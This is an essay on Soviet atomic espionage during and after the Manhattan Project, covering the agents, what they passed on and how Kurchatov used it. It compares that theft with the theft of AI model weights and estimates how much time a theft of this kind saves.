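# Atomic Espionage and the Soviet Bomb Compared with the Theft of AI Model Weights

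## The Soviet bomb, model weights and the question of time saved

Atomic espionage usually means the Soviet effort, during and after the Second World War, to obtain the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Agents inside the project passed bomb designs and production data to Moscow. On 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, RDS-1, which was closely modelled on an American one. The episode now interests people who work on artificial intelligence because a trained AI model is a file of numbers, and a rival who copies the file has the model.

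In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) used the bomb as a reference case for AI and other transformative technologies because its makers knew from the start how much it would matter and all five major powers in the Second World War tried to build one. He guessed that even an AI project guarded as closely as Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory in New Mexico, would leak its key ideas within two months to two years. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of the leading American model.

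### Fissile material and two kinds of bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron hits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If every fission causes two others, the number doubles at each step, and eighty doublings take one fission to about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Below a certain quantity of material, called the critical mass, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Setting off a bomb requires turning a safe arrangement of material into a critical one very fast.

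Only a few substances will sustain such a reaction. The two that mattered in the 1940s were uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and both are hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is only about one per cent heavier and chemically identical, so no chemical process will separate the two. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*, nobody had a proven method of separating them in quantity when the Americans began. Plutonium-239 hardly exists in nature. It forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used uranium, which is much easier than separating isotopes. But the used uranium is so radioactive that the Americans had to run the extraction plant by remote control.

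By Ord's breakdown, 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge, the complex in Tennessee that separated uranium-235. Another 20 per cent went to Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs. Ord warns against inferring difficulty directly from spending. Scientists were cheap to employ, but it was nearly impossible to find more of them, so spending understates the parts of the work that needed what he calls insight, as opposed to "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. Even so, most of the more than 125,000 people working on the project at its peak were not solving physics problems.

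The British recognized early that producing the fissile material would determine how soon a bomb could be built. Their MAUD Committee (1941), a group of physicists who studied whether a uranium bomb was possible, passed on an industrial estimate that uranium-235 for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee expected that working out how to fire the pieces together would take one or two months and cause no further delay, since it could be done at the same time. In this schedule, the material was on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date. The committee was far too optimistic about the uranium plant, which it priced at £5 million; the American plants cost more than forty times as much.

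The committee had in mind a gun-type bomb, in which an explosive charge drives one piece of uranium-235 into another. Each piece is too small to react alone, but together they exceed the critical mass. The design was simple enough for the Americans to use it on Hiroshima without a full-scale test. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the first such bomb by about 1 August 1945, a second before the end of the year and others at intervals of about sixty days. That schedule reflected the output of his uranium plants, and having a working gun design did not shorten it.

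The gun design would not work with plutonium. Plutonium from a reactor always contains some plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously, and these start the chain reaction while the two pieces are still approaching each other. The material then blows itself apart with little effect. The Los Alamos scientists established this in 1944 and turned to implosion, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. In an implosion design, shaped explosives surround a plutonium core and focus their blast inwards, squeezing the core until it becomes critical. A small device at the centre, the initiator, supplies neutrons at the right moment. The explosives have to push evenly from every side. Ord doubts that the Americans could have solved the problem in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

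Obtaining the material for a bomb is generally harder than assembling it, but implosion bombs are an exception. A stolen drawing is little help in building a gun-type bomb but may be a good deal of help in building an implosion bomb. This exception matters most here because RDS-1 was an implosion bomb.

### From the MAUD report to RDS-1

The MAUD Committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 was feasible and might be ready for use in the war. The report reached Moscow by October through a Soviet agent in London, but the Soviet government did not act on it at the time. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

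On 28 September 1942, in the Soviet State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942), Stalin told the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a bomb or uranium fuel was possible. He ordered only enough uranium-235 for laboratory physics. That same month the American government put Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project and gave it top priority. Over the next three years the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the work as it had in the previous three. The Soviet effort under the physicist Igor Kurchatov stayed small. Holloway estimates that it employed about a thousand people in early 1945, perhaps fewer.

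In the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, the Americans detonated a plutonium implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert. They dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the Soviet project into a crash programme. His edict for the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Beria with power over everything from geological surveys to the production of the bomb. In its last point, Stalin ordered Beria to organise foreign intelligence work on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, so spying was an official part of the programme from its first day.

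Kurchatov at first aimed for a bomb in 1947. He missed that date and later ones, and the first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, exploded on 29 August 1949. President Harry Truman announced the test to the American public on 23 September. In his statement, he recalled that nearly four years earlier he had said foreign research could catch up with American theoretical knowledge "in time" (Truman Library, 1949).

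### Model weights and what it takes to use them

An AI model that answers questions or writes computer code is a neural network, a very long calculation made up mostly of multiplication and addition. The model weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out random. In training, a computer runs the network on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights have reached values that work. A large model may have a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet.

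Training compute is the computing work needed to produce the weights, and inference compute is the work of running the finished model. By a common rule of thumb, training a network with N weights on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and producing one token of output takes about 2 × N, provided the network uses all its weights for every token. Training therefore takes about as much compute as generating 3 × D tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion tokens of output, which a hundred million people each using 3,000 tokens a day would generate in a hundred days. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training compute but still needs inference compute, which grows with use.

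A laptop can run a copy of a small AI model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. One with eight billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up four gigabytes, about as much as a film. Someone who has never trained a model can download it, disconnect her laptop from the internet and have the model write a letter to her landlord. The developer does not know that she is using it and cannot take it back. A stolen copy of a leading company's model would work in the same way, but it would need racks of specialised chips instead of a laptop.

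Besides weights, a rival might want algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for designing and training models, such as how to choose and mix the training text or how to keep a training run of several months from going wrong. A thief who has only the weights can run today's model but may not know how to build its successor. Stealing only the methods would still leave him to find the chips and pay for the training. Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in or obtaining the weights. The rival asks the model a great many questions, often through an ordinary customer account, and trains its own model on the answers.

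### When would the rival have arrived anyway?

For the bomb and for AI alike, the question is how much sooner the rival reached a capability because of the theft. Time saved is the difference between two dates:

time saved = (date of arrival without the theft) − (date of arrival with the theft)

The Soviet Union, aided by espionage, tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The time the theft saved can only be estimated, because nobody knows when the test would have happened without it. Ord notes that people often put the gain at one to two years.

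The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, RDS-1, four years and six weeks after the American Trinity test. That interval measures how far the Soviet Union finished behind the United States with the theft included, so it would be the same however much time the theft saved. The theft saved three years if Soviet scientists working unaided would have tested a bomb in August 1952, and no time if they would have tested one in August 1949 regardless.

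The two countries also started from different positions. The Americans needed a little under three years from the full commitment of September 1942 to Trinity. The Soviet crash programme took four, even with a proven American design to work from. This difference does not show that the theft hardly helped, because the Soviet Union began its programme in a ruined country and, as Holloway points out, did not know in August 1945 where its uranium would come from.

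Surprise is also a poor measure of the time espionage saved. William Burr, who directs nuclear documentation at the National Security Archive, writes that the Soviet test came one to four years sooner than American analysts had expected. It was also two years late by Kurchatov's original schedule. Both comparisons depend on a forecast, which can be wrong for reasons unrelated to spying, such as a bad guess about Soviet uranium ore.

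An estimate of the time saved has to remove the theft and leave everything else in place. Hiroshima would still have proved to Stalin that the bomb worked. The American government would still have published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project, which came out within days of Nagasaki and left out implosion. Soviet physics would have been just as strong. By 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb needed about ten kilograms of uranium-235, in a paper that the German invasion kept from publication. Holloway thinks such physicists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. He also says that if the Soviet plants had produced enriched uranium earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type one, which did not require the secret of implosion.

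The value of a stolen document also depends on how long the project's other tasks take, because only shortening the critical path brings the finishing date forward. In a hypothetical project, making plutonium takes four years and designing the bomb, done in parallel, takes three. A theft that cuts the design work to one year saves two years of labour but doesn't change the finishing date, because the plutonium still takes four years. If the design work would otherwise take six years, cutting it to one year brings the bomb forward by two years, from year six to year four, when the plutonium is ready.

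With AI, the theft under discussion mostly lies in the future, so one has to forecast both dates. The natural starting point is the frontier lag, the number of months by which a follower's best model trails the leader's. If the lag is eight months and the follower would need two months to get a newly finished stolen model running on its own chips, the theft saves six months. This assumes that the follower would otherwise have kept its pace. The lag also shares a flaw with the four-year interval, because it can already include some of the benefit of copying. If the follower has been distilling the leader's models all along, its lag without any copying would be longer than eight months.

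## What Soviet agents learned from the Manhattan Project

On 5 April 1942, Moscow sent its intelligence station in New York seven questions about uranium. It wanted to know how the Americans separated uranium-235 in the laboratory and in the factory, how far they had got with a bomb, who was developing the casing and how the bomb would be set off. It also asked about protection from radioactivity and German progress. By the end of 1945, Soviet agents had answered most of these questions, some of them several times.

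Two rival services collected the intelligence: the state security service, which historians call the KGB for convenience because its name kept changing, and the GRU, or military intelligence. The list of questions is known from *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, by Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer turned journalist. He spent two years in the KGB archive and filled 1,115 pages with notes, according to the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Publishes The Vassiliev Notebooks Online*. His notebooks are the fullest record of the atomic spying, but they are one man's notes on closed files, and the Wilson Center's *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks and the Documentation of Soviet Intelligence Operations* describes his access as "not unfettered".

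Some of what he copied can be checked against Venona, the American project that decrypted some of the messages between Moscow and its stations abroad. No comparable source exists for the GRU. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says almost nothing is known about the GRU's atomic operations.

### The London sources

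John Cairncross, a secret member of the British Communist Party, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister whose committee supervised the British atomic programme. Late in 1941 he gave the KGB its first atomic documents, which almost certainly included the MAUD report. In August 1945 Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, wrote that this material had been the starting point for Soviet work on atomic energy. However, Fitin had good reason to praise his own service, and the Soviet government had not acted on the report for most of a year.

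Cairncross supplied policy papers. For the science, the KGB relied on Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist who had worked since January 1942 on the British project in Cambridge. Britain and the United States were exchanging technical reports, so Broda could read American results without leaving England. In March 1944 he gave the KGB an American design for an experimental reactor, which he said contained all the information needed to build one. That summer a colleague who was leaving for Canada lent him the key to the library of secret reports, and the KGB copied the key. A secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Association, known in the files as "Tina", had supplied more than 35 further reports on the project by June 1945.

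Vassiliev found that Moscow was still complaining in November 1944 that most of its information about the American project came from England. Its New York station had recruited one atomic agent, an engineer who did not know where his information was going.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist, fled to Britain in 1933 and joined the British atomic project under Rudolf Peierls in 1941. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he offered his services to the Soviets through another German exile late that year, and he later said his reason was that he believed they had a right to know about the bomb. The KGB's file dates his recruitment by the GRU to August 1941. In either case he volunteered, and he passed British research to the GRU for the next two years.

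At the end of 1943 Fuchs went to New York with a group of British scientists, and the GRU handed him over to the KGB. His new contact was Harry Gold, an American chemist. The GRU had arranged for Fuchs to stand in the street holding a book and a tennis ball while Gold, wearing gloves, carried a third glove. Haynes reports that KGB officers thought no arrangement could have been more conspicuous, but the two men made contact.

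In New York, Fuchs did theoretical work on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235. A diffusion plant pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the molecules containing uranium-235 get through slightly more often because they are lighter. Each barrier separates very little, so the gas has to pass through thousands, and small disturbances in the flow can disrupt the whole chain. Fuchs gave Gold his first papers in February 1944 and another 50 pages in March. In June he delivered the third part of a report on fluctuations and the calculations behind it.

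How much else Fuchs could see is uncertain. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme for Congress, counted him among three Britons with complete access to the diffusion work at Columbia University. Karl Cohen, who led theoretical physics there, told the FBI that he had met Fuchs frequently between December 1943 and April 1944 and thought of him as his British counterpart. But in April 1944 Fuchs told the KGB that the Americans were deliberately restricting his work and keeping information from him. The study was written soon after the scandal and probably overstated his access to the plant. It is less likely to have exaggerated his knowledge of the theory of the process, since some of that theory was his own work.

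Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, and the KGB lost track of him. It assumed he had gone back to England until November, when Gold learned from Fuchs's sister that he was in New Mexico. Gold and Fuchs met again at her house in February 1945, and Fuchs handed over his working notes. Gold offered him $1,000, but Fuchs refused it, saying the Soviets needed the money more than he did.

Fuchs was now working on implosion in the Theoretical Division. In June 1945 he met Gold in New Mexico and gave him a large batch of papers, including the bomb's design. He also told Gold that the Americans would test it around 10 July; the test took place on 16 July. In his confession, which the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* reproduces in part, he called giving away the principle of the plutonium bomb "the worst I have done".

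Fuchs delivered more in September 1945 and continued spying after he returned to Britain in 1946 to head theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He said he began to withhold some information there. He last handed over information in February or March 1949, about six months before the Soviet test. He also knew about early work on the hydrogen bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he attended the Los Alamos conference that reviewed the designs that existed at the time. What he passed on from it, and whether it helped, is still disputed.

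### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at eighteen and went to Los Alamos, where he learned that the laboratory was building an atomic bomb. In October 1944, at nineteen, he came to New York on leave and tried to reach the Soviets through Artkino, a distributor of Soviet films. Its director wanted nothing to do with military secrets and sent him to a journalist on a Russian-language newspaper who had links to the KGB.

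The journalist's account of the meeting is among the papers that Vassiliev copied. Hall bit his nails, talked politics for an hour and then produced a neatly written report. When the journalist asked why he was giving American secrets to the Soviet Union, Hall said it was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon. He added that if other countries were going to have it anyway, the Soviets should know enough not to be blackmailed at a peace conference. The journalist worried about a police trap, so his wife pretended to go shopping to look over the street. Hall was still unsure that he had reached anyone official, so he sent his friend Saville Sax to the Soviet consulate with a second copy of the report.

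This first delivery contained little about implosion. The journalist, writing from memory, described the bomb as a kind of cannon, which sounds like the gun design. He also reported that a two-ton bomb would equal 20 to 50 ordinary bombs of the same weight, or at most a hundred tons of explosive, whereas the Nagasaki bomb had the force of about 20,000 tons. Either he misheard or Hall, who said that the structure of the bomb was not his department, did not yet know. The report's list of scientists and its account of the secret laboratory near Santa Fe were more useful.

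Hall's later deliveries were more technical. In the spring of 1945 Sax took a bus to New Mexico, copied Hall's notes in milk, which dries invisible, onto a newspaper, and burned the originals. The KGB officer in New York struggled to develop the text and lost a few words, but judged the material very valuable. A cable of 26 May 1945, which the Venona codebreakers later read, shows that the material covered methods of separating uranium isotopes. By summer Hall was also reporting on the construction of the bomb and the date of the test.

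On 4 July 1945 the New York station cabled Moscow with technical details of the first bomb. The details came from Fuchs, Hall and David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, whose reports mostly overlapped. Haynes calls this combination of a senior physicist, a junior physicist and a machinist ideal. An intelligence service with only one source has to wonder whether he is mistaken, boastful or under enemy control. Hall had approached the Soviets without help from Fuchs, so his agreement was evidence that Fuchs was telling the truth. It is harder to say how complete Hall's account of implosion was, because the surviving summaries list the subjects he covered but do not reproduce his text.

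Hall was nearly found out. Early in 1945 his roommate at Los Alamos complained about keeping the project secret from the Soviets and said that he would tell them if he could. Hall hinted that he had already taken steps to do so. The roommate was frightened and moved out within two weeks. Moscow did not hear of this until the summer, and it then treated Hall as exposed. As far as the KGB could learn, though, the roommate told nobody.

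### Other agents, and what they delivered

David Greenglass machined moulds for the implosion bomb's shaped explosives, known as lenses. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who ran a ring of engineers for the KGB, recruited him through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass supplied sketches of the lens moulds, a 22-page description of the bomb, and 33 pages of calculations and other material, some of it on the electromagnetic method of separating uranium-235. The KGB graded the 33 pages highly valuable.

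The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy judged Greenglass the least useful of the atomic spies it knew about. When a Soviet official asked him for the mathematical formula for the lenses, he could not provide it. But he may have known things about making the lens moulds that Fuchs, a theorist, did not. The committee also accepted that he had picked up information well beyond his job, which would explain how a machinist could hand over material on isotope separation.

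Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Montreal, gave a GRU officer laboratory samples of uranium-235 and of uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. He had made three visits to the Chicago laboratory where the Americans developed their reactors, and he confessed to writing the Soviets a general report on atomic energy. He claimed that most of it was about to be published anyway. The committee did not believe him and assumed, as a precaution, that he had told the Soviets everything he knew, though it had not established this.

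Bruno Pontecorvo was an Italian-born reactor physicist on the same Canadian project. The committee ranked him second to Fuchs because he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, but it admitted that he might have passed no information before then.

Russell McNutt, the engineer the KGB had recruited in New York, was a friend of Rosenberg's and worked for Kellex, the company designing the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. In February 1944 he provided an assembly drawing for one section of the plant, and in May 1945 a plan of the equipment in one of its buildings, with four pages of blueprints. Between those deliveries he often worked on ventilation and water pipes. Moscow badly wanted him at Oak Ridge, where Kellex had offered him a post, but he had put $20,000 into a summer hotel and would not leave New York.

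George Koval, a GRU agent, worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Ohio. He was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents as a young man and took an engineering degree in Moscow before the GRU sent him back. The American army drafted him, tested him and, by chance, assigned him to the Manhattan Project. Haynes is not sure how much of the published story is reliable.

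Even less is known about Oscar Seborer, an army technician at Los Alamos. Haynes and his colleague Harvey Klehr identified him as a Soviet source only in 2019, and nobody has established what he delivered.

| Agent | Access | Period | Known or probable deliveries | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Secretary to the minister overseeing British atomic work | 1941 | British government papers, almost certainly including the MAUD report | Vassiliev |
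| Engelbert Broda | British project in Cambridge; American reports sent there | 1942–45 | Design of an experimental reactor; American research reports | Vassiliev |
| Klaus Fuchs | British project; diffusion work in New York; Los Alamos; Harwell | 1941–49 | Isotope separation; implosion design; date of the test | Confession, Venona, Vassiliev |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | 1944–45 | Names and sites; separation methods; bomb construction | Venona, Vassiliev |
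| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | 1945, with a uranium sample in 1948 | Lens moulds; description of the bomb | Court testimony, Venona, Vassiliev |
| Allan Nunn May | Physicist in Montreal; visits to Chicago | 1945 | Uranium samples; general report, probably with reactor data | Confession, a defector's papers |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer at Kellex in New York | 1944–45 | Partial plans of the diffusion plant | Vassiliev |
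| George Koval | Radiation safety at Oak Ridge and in Ohio | To 1946 | Uncertain | Fragments about the GRU |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos | To about 1946 | Unknown | Research published in 2019 |

The evidence that Soviet agents learned about bomb design is strong. Fuchs confessed to giving away the implosion principle, and the KGB's notes show two other sources at Los Alamos reporting on the same bomb. The agents also reported widely on production methods, but less evenly. Fuchs knew the theory of gaseous diffusion, McNutt had drawings of parts of the plant, and Broda had American reactor reports. No confirmed source worked at the Hanford plutonium plant, which the KGB still listed as a target in the autumn of 1945. Published Soviet papers, above all Kurchatov's written assessments of the material he received, are also evidence of what the agents learned.

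The physical samples were tiny. Nunn May's were laboratory specimens, far short of the kilograms a bomb needs. Greenglass's sample, which the KGB sent to Moscow in December 1948, was uranium-238, the common isotope. Rosenberg said Greenglass had also kept a little plutonium in a lead box until Rosenberg told him to throw it in the river.

Moscow received only patchy news of the project's progress. The agents gave good warning of the July test, but on 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Moscow was still asking its New York station whether it had heard anything about a test. The KGB learned the details of the Hiroshima bombing from an American press conference.

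Histories often say that Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages in total, a figure from *Spies* (2009), which Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev based largely on the notebooks. The notebooks support a smaller number for the war years. A KGB plan from the autumn of 1945 mentions up to 3,000 pages of the KGB's own material at Kurchatov's laboratory. GRU papers and later deliveries from Fuchs could account for the rest, but the page counts for individual deliveries in the KGB notes fall far short of 10,000. It is best to treat 3,000 as documented and 10,000 as possible. Neither number measures how much the Soviets learned, because several agents reported the same facts.

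### Why it worked

Skill was not the main reason Soviet agents learned so much. Stalin's purges had nearly destroyed the KGB's American network, and Haynes says that only one experienced officer was left in the country by early 1941. The KGB and the GRU then interfered with each other's work. The KGB spent several years trying to recruit Clarence Hiskey, a Communist chemist on the project, without understanding that he kept rebuffing it because he already worked for the GRU. In August 1943 Fitin complained to his superiors that the two services were pursuing the same small circle of scientists and might expose each other. The New York station was so disorganised that in the summer of 1944 a stranger walked into the consulate with a top secret document on the bomb and left without anyone learning his name.

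The best sources volunteered. Fuchs and Hall offered information because they believed in the Soviet cause or thought the secrecy was wrong, and Broda took offence at any hint of payment. The KGB pressed small sums on its agents anyway, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought this was partly to gain a hold over them. Greenglass willingly took $850 for his deliveries. Money hardly mattered to the others, so there were no suspicious bank accounts to notice.

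Most of the known agents had a Communist past, and some of it was on record. The British government knew in 1941 that the Gestapo had listed Fuchs as a Communist, but it could not check the claim and gave little weight to an accusation from the Gestapo. When Fuchs joined the mission to America, MI5 had one day to review his case, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Spy Who Changed the World*. Groves had insisted that the British clear their own people, and his staff accepted their word without further inquiry.

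A shortage of talent explains much of this haste. About 200,000 people worked on the project in the three countries, but by the committee's estimate only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviets anything vital. These were also the people the project could least do without. American scientists told the committee almost unanimously that they could not have built the bomb in the time available without their British and Canadian colleagues. The army watched everyone, rather than concentrating on these few hundred, because it was trying to hide the project's existence.

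Groves was also protecting the project mainly from Germany, which the Americans feared was building a bomb. Haynes puts the Soviet Union, then an ally, fourth on the list of counterintelligence targets, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. Security did well against Germany, since no German agent is known to have got into the project. Groves had to finish the bomb during the war and wanted to keep Congress from asking what it was costing. A public spy trial would have helped with neither. Klehr told Pruitt, writing for History.com, that this was why nobody arrested Hiskey. Charging him would have revealed what he was working on. The army instead called him up as a reserve officer and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war.

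The division between the army and the FBI made things worse. The army investigated the project's staff itself and did not tell the FBI what the project was, and the Bureau took a couple of years to work it out. In 1944 agents from both services followed the chemist Martin Kamen to lunch with a Soviet diplomat in San Francisco and ran into each other in the restaurant doorway. The two could still cooperate, as when the FBI spotted Hiskey meeting a GRU officer and the army removed him.

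The committee laid much of the blame on the exclusion of the FBI. That explanation is plausible for Greenglass, who had joined the Young Communist League in New York at sixteen, and for Hall, who had also been a member. It is less convincing for Fuchs, who had spent most of his life in Germany, where the committee admits the FBI could not have asked questions during the war.

### How late the discovery came

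In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed Nunn May. The British arrested Nunn May early in 1946, and a court sentenced him to ten years. Fuchs's name was in a notebook among the Canadian spy papers, according to *Time*'s *Worse Than Murder*, but for years nobody saw its significance. MI5 looked into Fuchs again when he went to Harwell and found nothing against him.

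Moscow reacted faster. In September 1945, after learning that Western counterintelligence was tightening security around the atomic project, it told its London and New York stations to pause some meetings for two or three months. In late October, after the FBI had detained another agent, it suspended contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Rosenberg and Gold. By then they had delivered the description of the bomb.

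American codebreakers on the Venona project identified Fuchs from old Soviet cables, many of which they could read because the Soviets had been careless. Some messages from 1944 described a scientist code-named "Rest" who had moved from England to New York. MI5 says that investigators narrowed the candidates to Fuchs and Peierls before settling on Fuchs. A memorandum by the codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), dates the identification to August 1949, the month the Soviets tested RDS-1.

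The British could not produce the cables in court without revealing that they had broken the code, so they needed a confession. William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, met Fuchs repeatedly, using his father's move to East Germany as a pretext, and accused him in December. Fuchs denied it, but on 27 January 1950 he dictated and signed a confession. A court gave him the maximum sentence of fourteen years.

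The FBI was able to trace Greenglass and Rosenberg through Fuchs because the KGB, against good practice, had once used the same courier for two sources. In June 1945 the KGB had no spare courier, so it told Gold to collect material from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip. In 1950 Fuchs described his contact, and he later identified Gold from a photograph the FBI showed him. Gold confessed and remembered a soldier's flat in Albuquerque, which led the FBI to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg. Haynes believes there would have been no Rosenberg case if Gold had not visited both men on that trip.

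In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could name only three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them to the Soviets: Fuchs, Nunn May and Greenglass. The list did not include Hall. A 1953 KGB memorandum notes that American investigators had questioned two more agents in 1951. One of them, probably Hall, had supplied atomic information. Nobody prosecuted Hall, and the public learned of his role in the mid-1990s, when the American government released the Venona decrypts. Several cover names in those cables remain unidentified.

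## How Soviet scientists checked and used the stolen information

A stolen report saved the Soviet Union time only once someone in Moscow believed it and a laboratory changed its plans because of it. The MAUD report arrived in October 1941, and this took about a year. Beria controlled the intelligence files but did not know enough physics to judge them, and the physicists qualified to do so had not seen them.

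### Beria's distrust

Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Beria suspected the British agents because their material seemed too good. According to a KGB officer's letter in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge resources on work "which had no future".

This worry was reasonable, because a uranium programme would have made a good decoy. A country could spend money on one for years before anyone could say it had failed. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, the Soviets had until then assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future. Anyone who could not follow the calculations would therefore have had trouble telling a true account of the British findings from an invented one. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa later complained to Stalin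 that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but could not read the score.

Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, who work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory, describe Beria more favourably in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (2025). They write that he treated the reports "with the utmost care" and summarised them for Stalin in the autumn of 1942. In Holloway's account, news of German work on a bomb reached Stalin by a different route and helped to bring about the decree of September 1942.

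Stalin was also wary of what the intelligence services reported about the American bomb, as he had been of their reports before the German invasion, according to Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence*.

Until Hiroshima, even officials who accepted the reports did not give Kurchatov the resources to use much of what he had learned about making a bomb. On 29 September 1944 he wrote to Beria that he had spent a month studying 3,000 new pages, which showed an effort abroad without precedent in the history of science. He added that the Soviet work remained "completely unsatisfactory", above all in raw materials and isotope separation. The following May he and Beria asked for another 400 people for his laboratory.

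### What Kurchatov found in the files

Kurchatov first read the intelligence in October or November 1942, and on 27 November he sent an analysis to Vyacheslav Molotov, who oversaw the uranium work at the time. He concluded that very good physicists had written the MAUD report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

The MAUD report's figure of 25 pounds of uranium-235, or about 11 kilograms, was close to the ten kilograms that the Soviet physicists Zeldovich and Khariton had already calculated in 1941. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations started from a paper on critical mass that Peierls had published openly. Still, anyone who knew the Soviet result could see that the British one was plausible.

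In 1943 Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, one of two officials who supervised the work from day to day, that espionage had supplied "very important guidelines for our research" and allowed his laboratory to skip many laborious stages. Kurchatov wanted more support and more documents, so he had a reason to praise what he had received. His comments on particular problems are more convincing, because in some of them he effectively admitted that Soviet specialists had been wrong.

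The clearest admission concerns the separation of uranium isotopes. Soviet researchers had worked only on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Kurchatov learned from the files that scientists abroad considered diffusion through a porous membrane the only rational method. In a 14-page memorandum, excerpted in TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025), he wrote that this choice "was unexpected by our physicists and chemists", who had believed diffusion was practically useless for heavy elements. By 30 July 1943 his plans included a diffusion machine with twenty stages.

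This change of course did not help build the first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, which exploded in 1949 with a plutonium core. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Centrifuges eventually replaced diffusion, so the Soviet specialists had backed a sound principle before anyone could make it work on a large scale.

The intelligence on plutonium mattered more. Soviet agents delivered detailed information about the metal in early 1943, and plutonium soon became the preferred material for the bomb, according to *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996). Kurchatov's laboratory planned around plutonium for more than a year before anyone in the country had seen any. The laboratory could make traces only after its cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, started up in September 1944. Kurchatov's brother Boris then began to study the element's chemistry.

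After Fuchs reached Los Alamos, he sent word that plutonium fissions spontaneously, which had forced the Americans to abandon a gun-type plutonium bomb. Holloway says this was totally new to the Soviet physicists. They could hardly have discovered it themselves, because the isotope responsible, plutonium-240, builds up in a reactor, and the first Soviet reactor did not run until December 1946. Without the warning, they might have spent the two years before then designing a gun-type bomb that could not work. Kurchatov also learned from intelligence about xenon poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down.

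The collection of reports kept growing. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes an account by Yakov Terletsky, a physicist who joined the KGB's atomic department after the war. He recalled finding about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American. His figure makes the higher of the two usual estimates of how much was stolen more believable, but it rests on his memory alone.

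### Passing on results without a source

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he proposed promising lines of research and raised ideas in meetings and seminars. The physicists investigated them independently. Many believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and others attributed his suggestions to remarkable scientific intuition. Khariton, who would design the bomb, was one of the few who saw some of the material itself.

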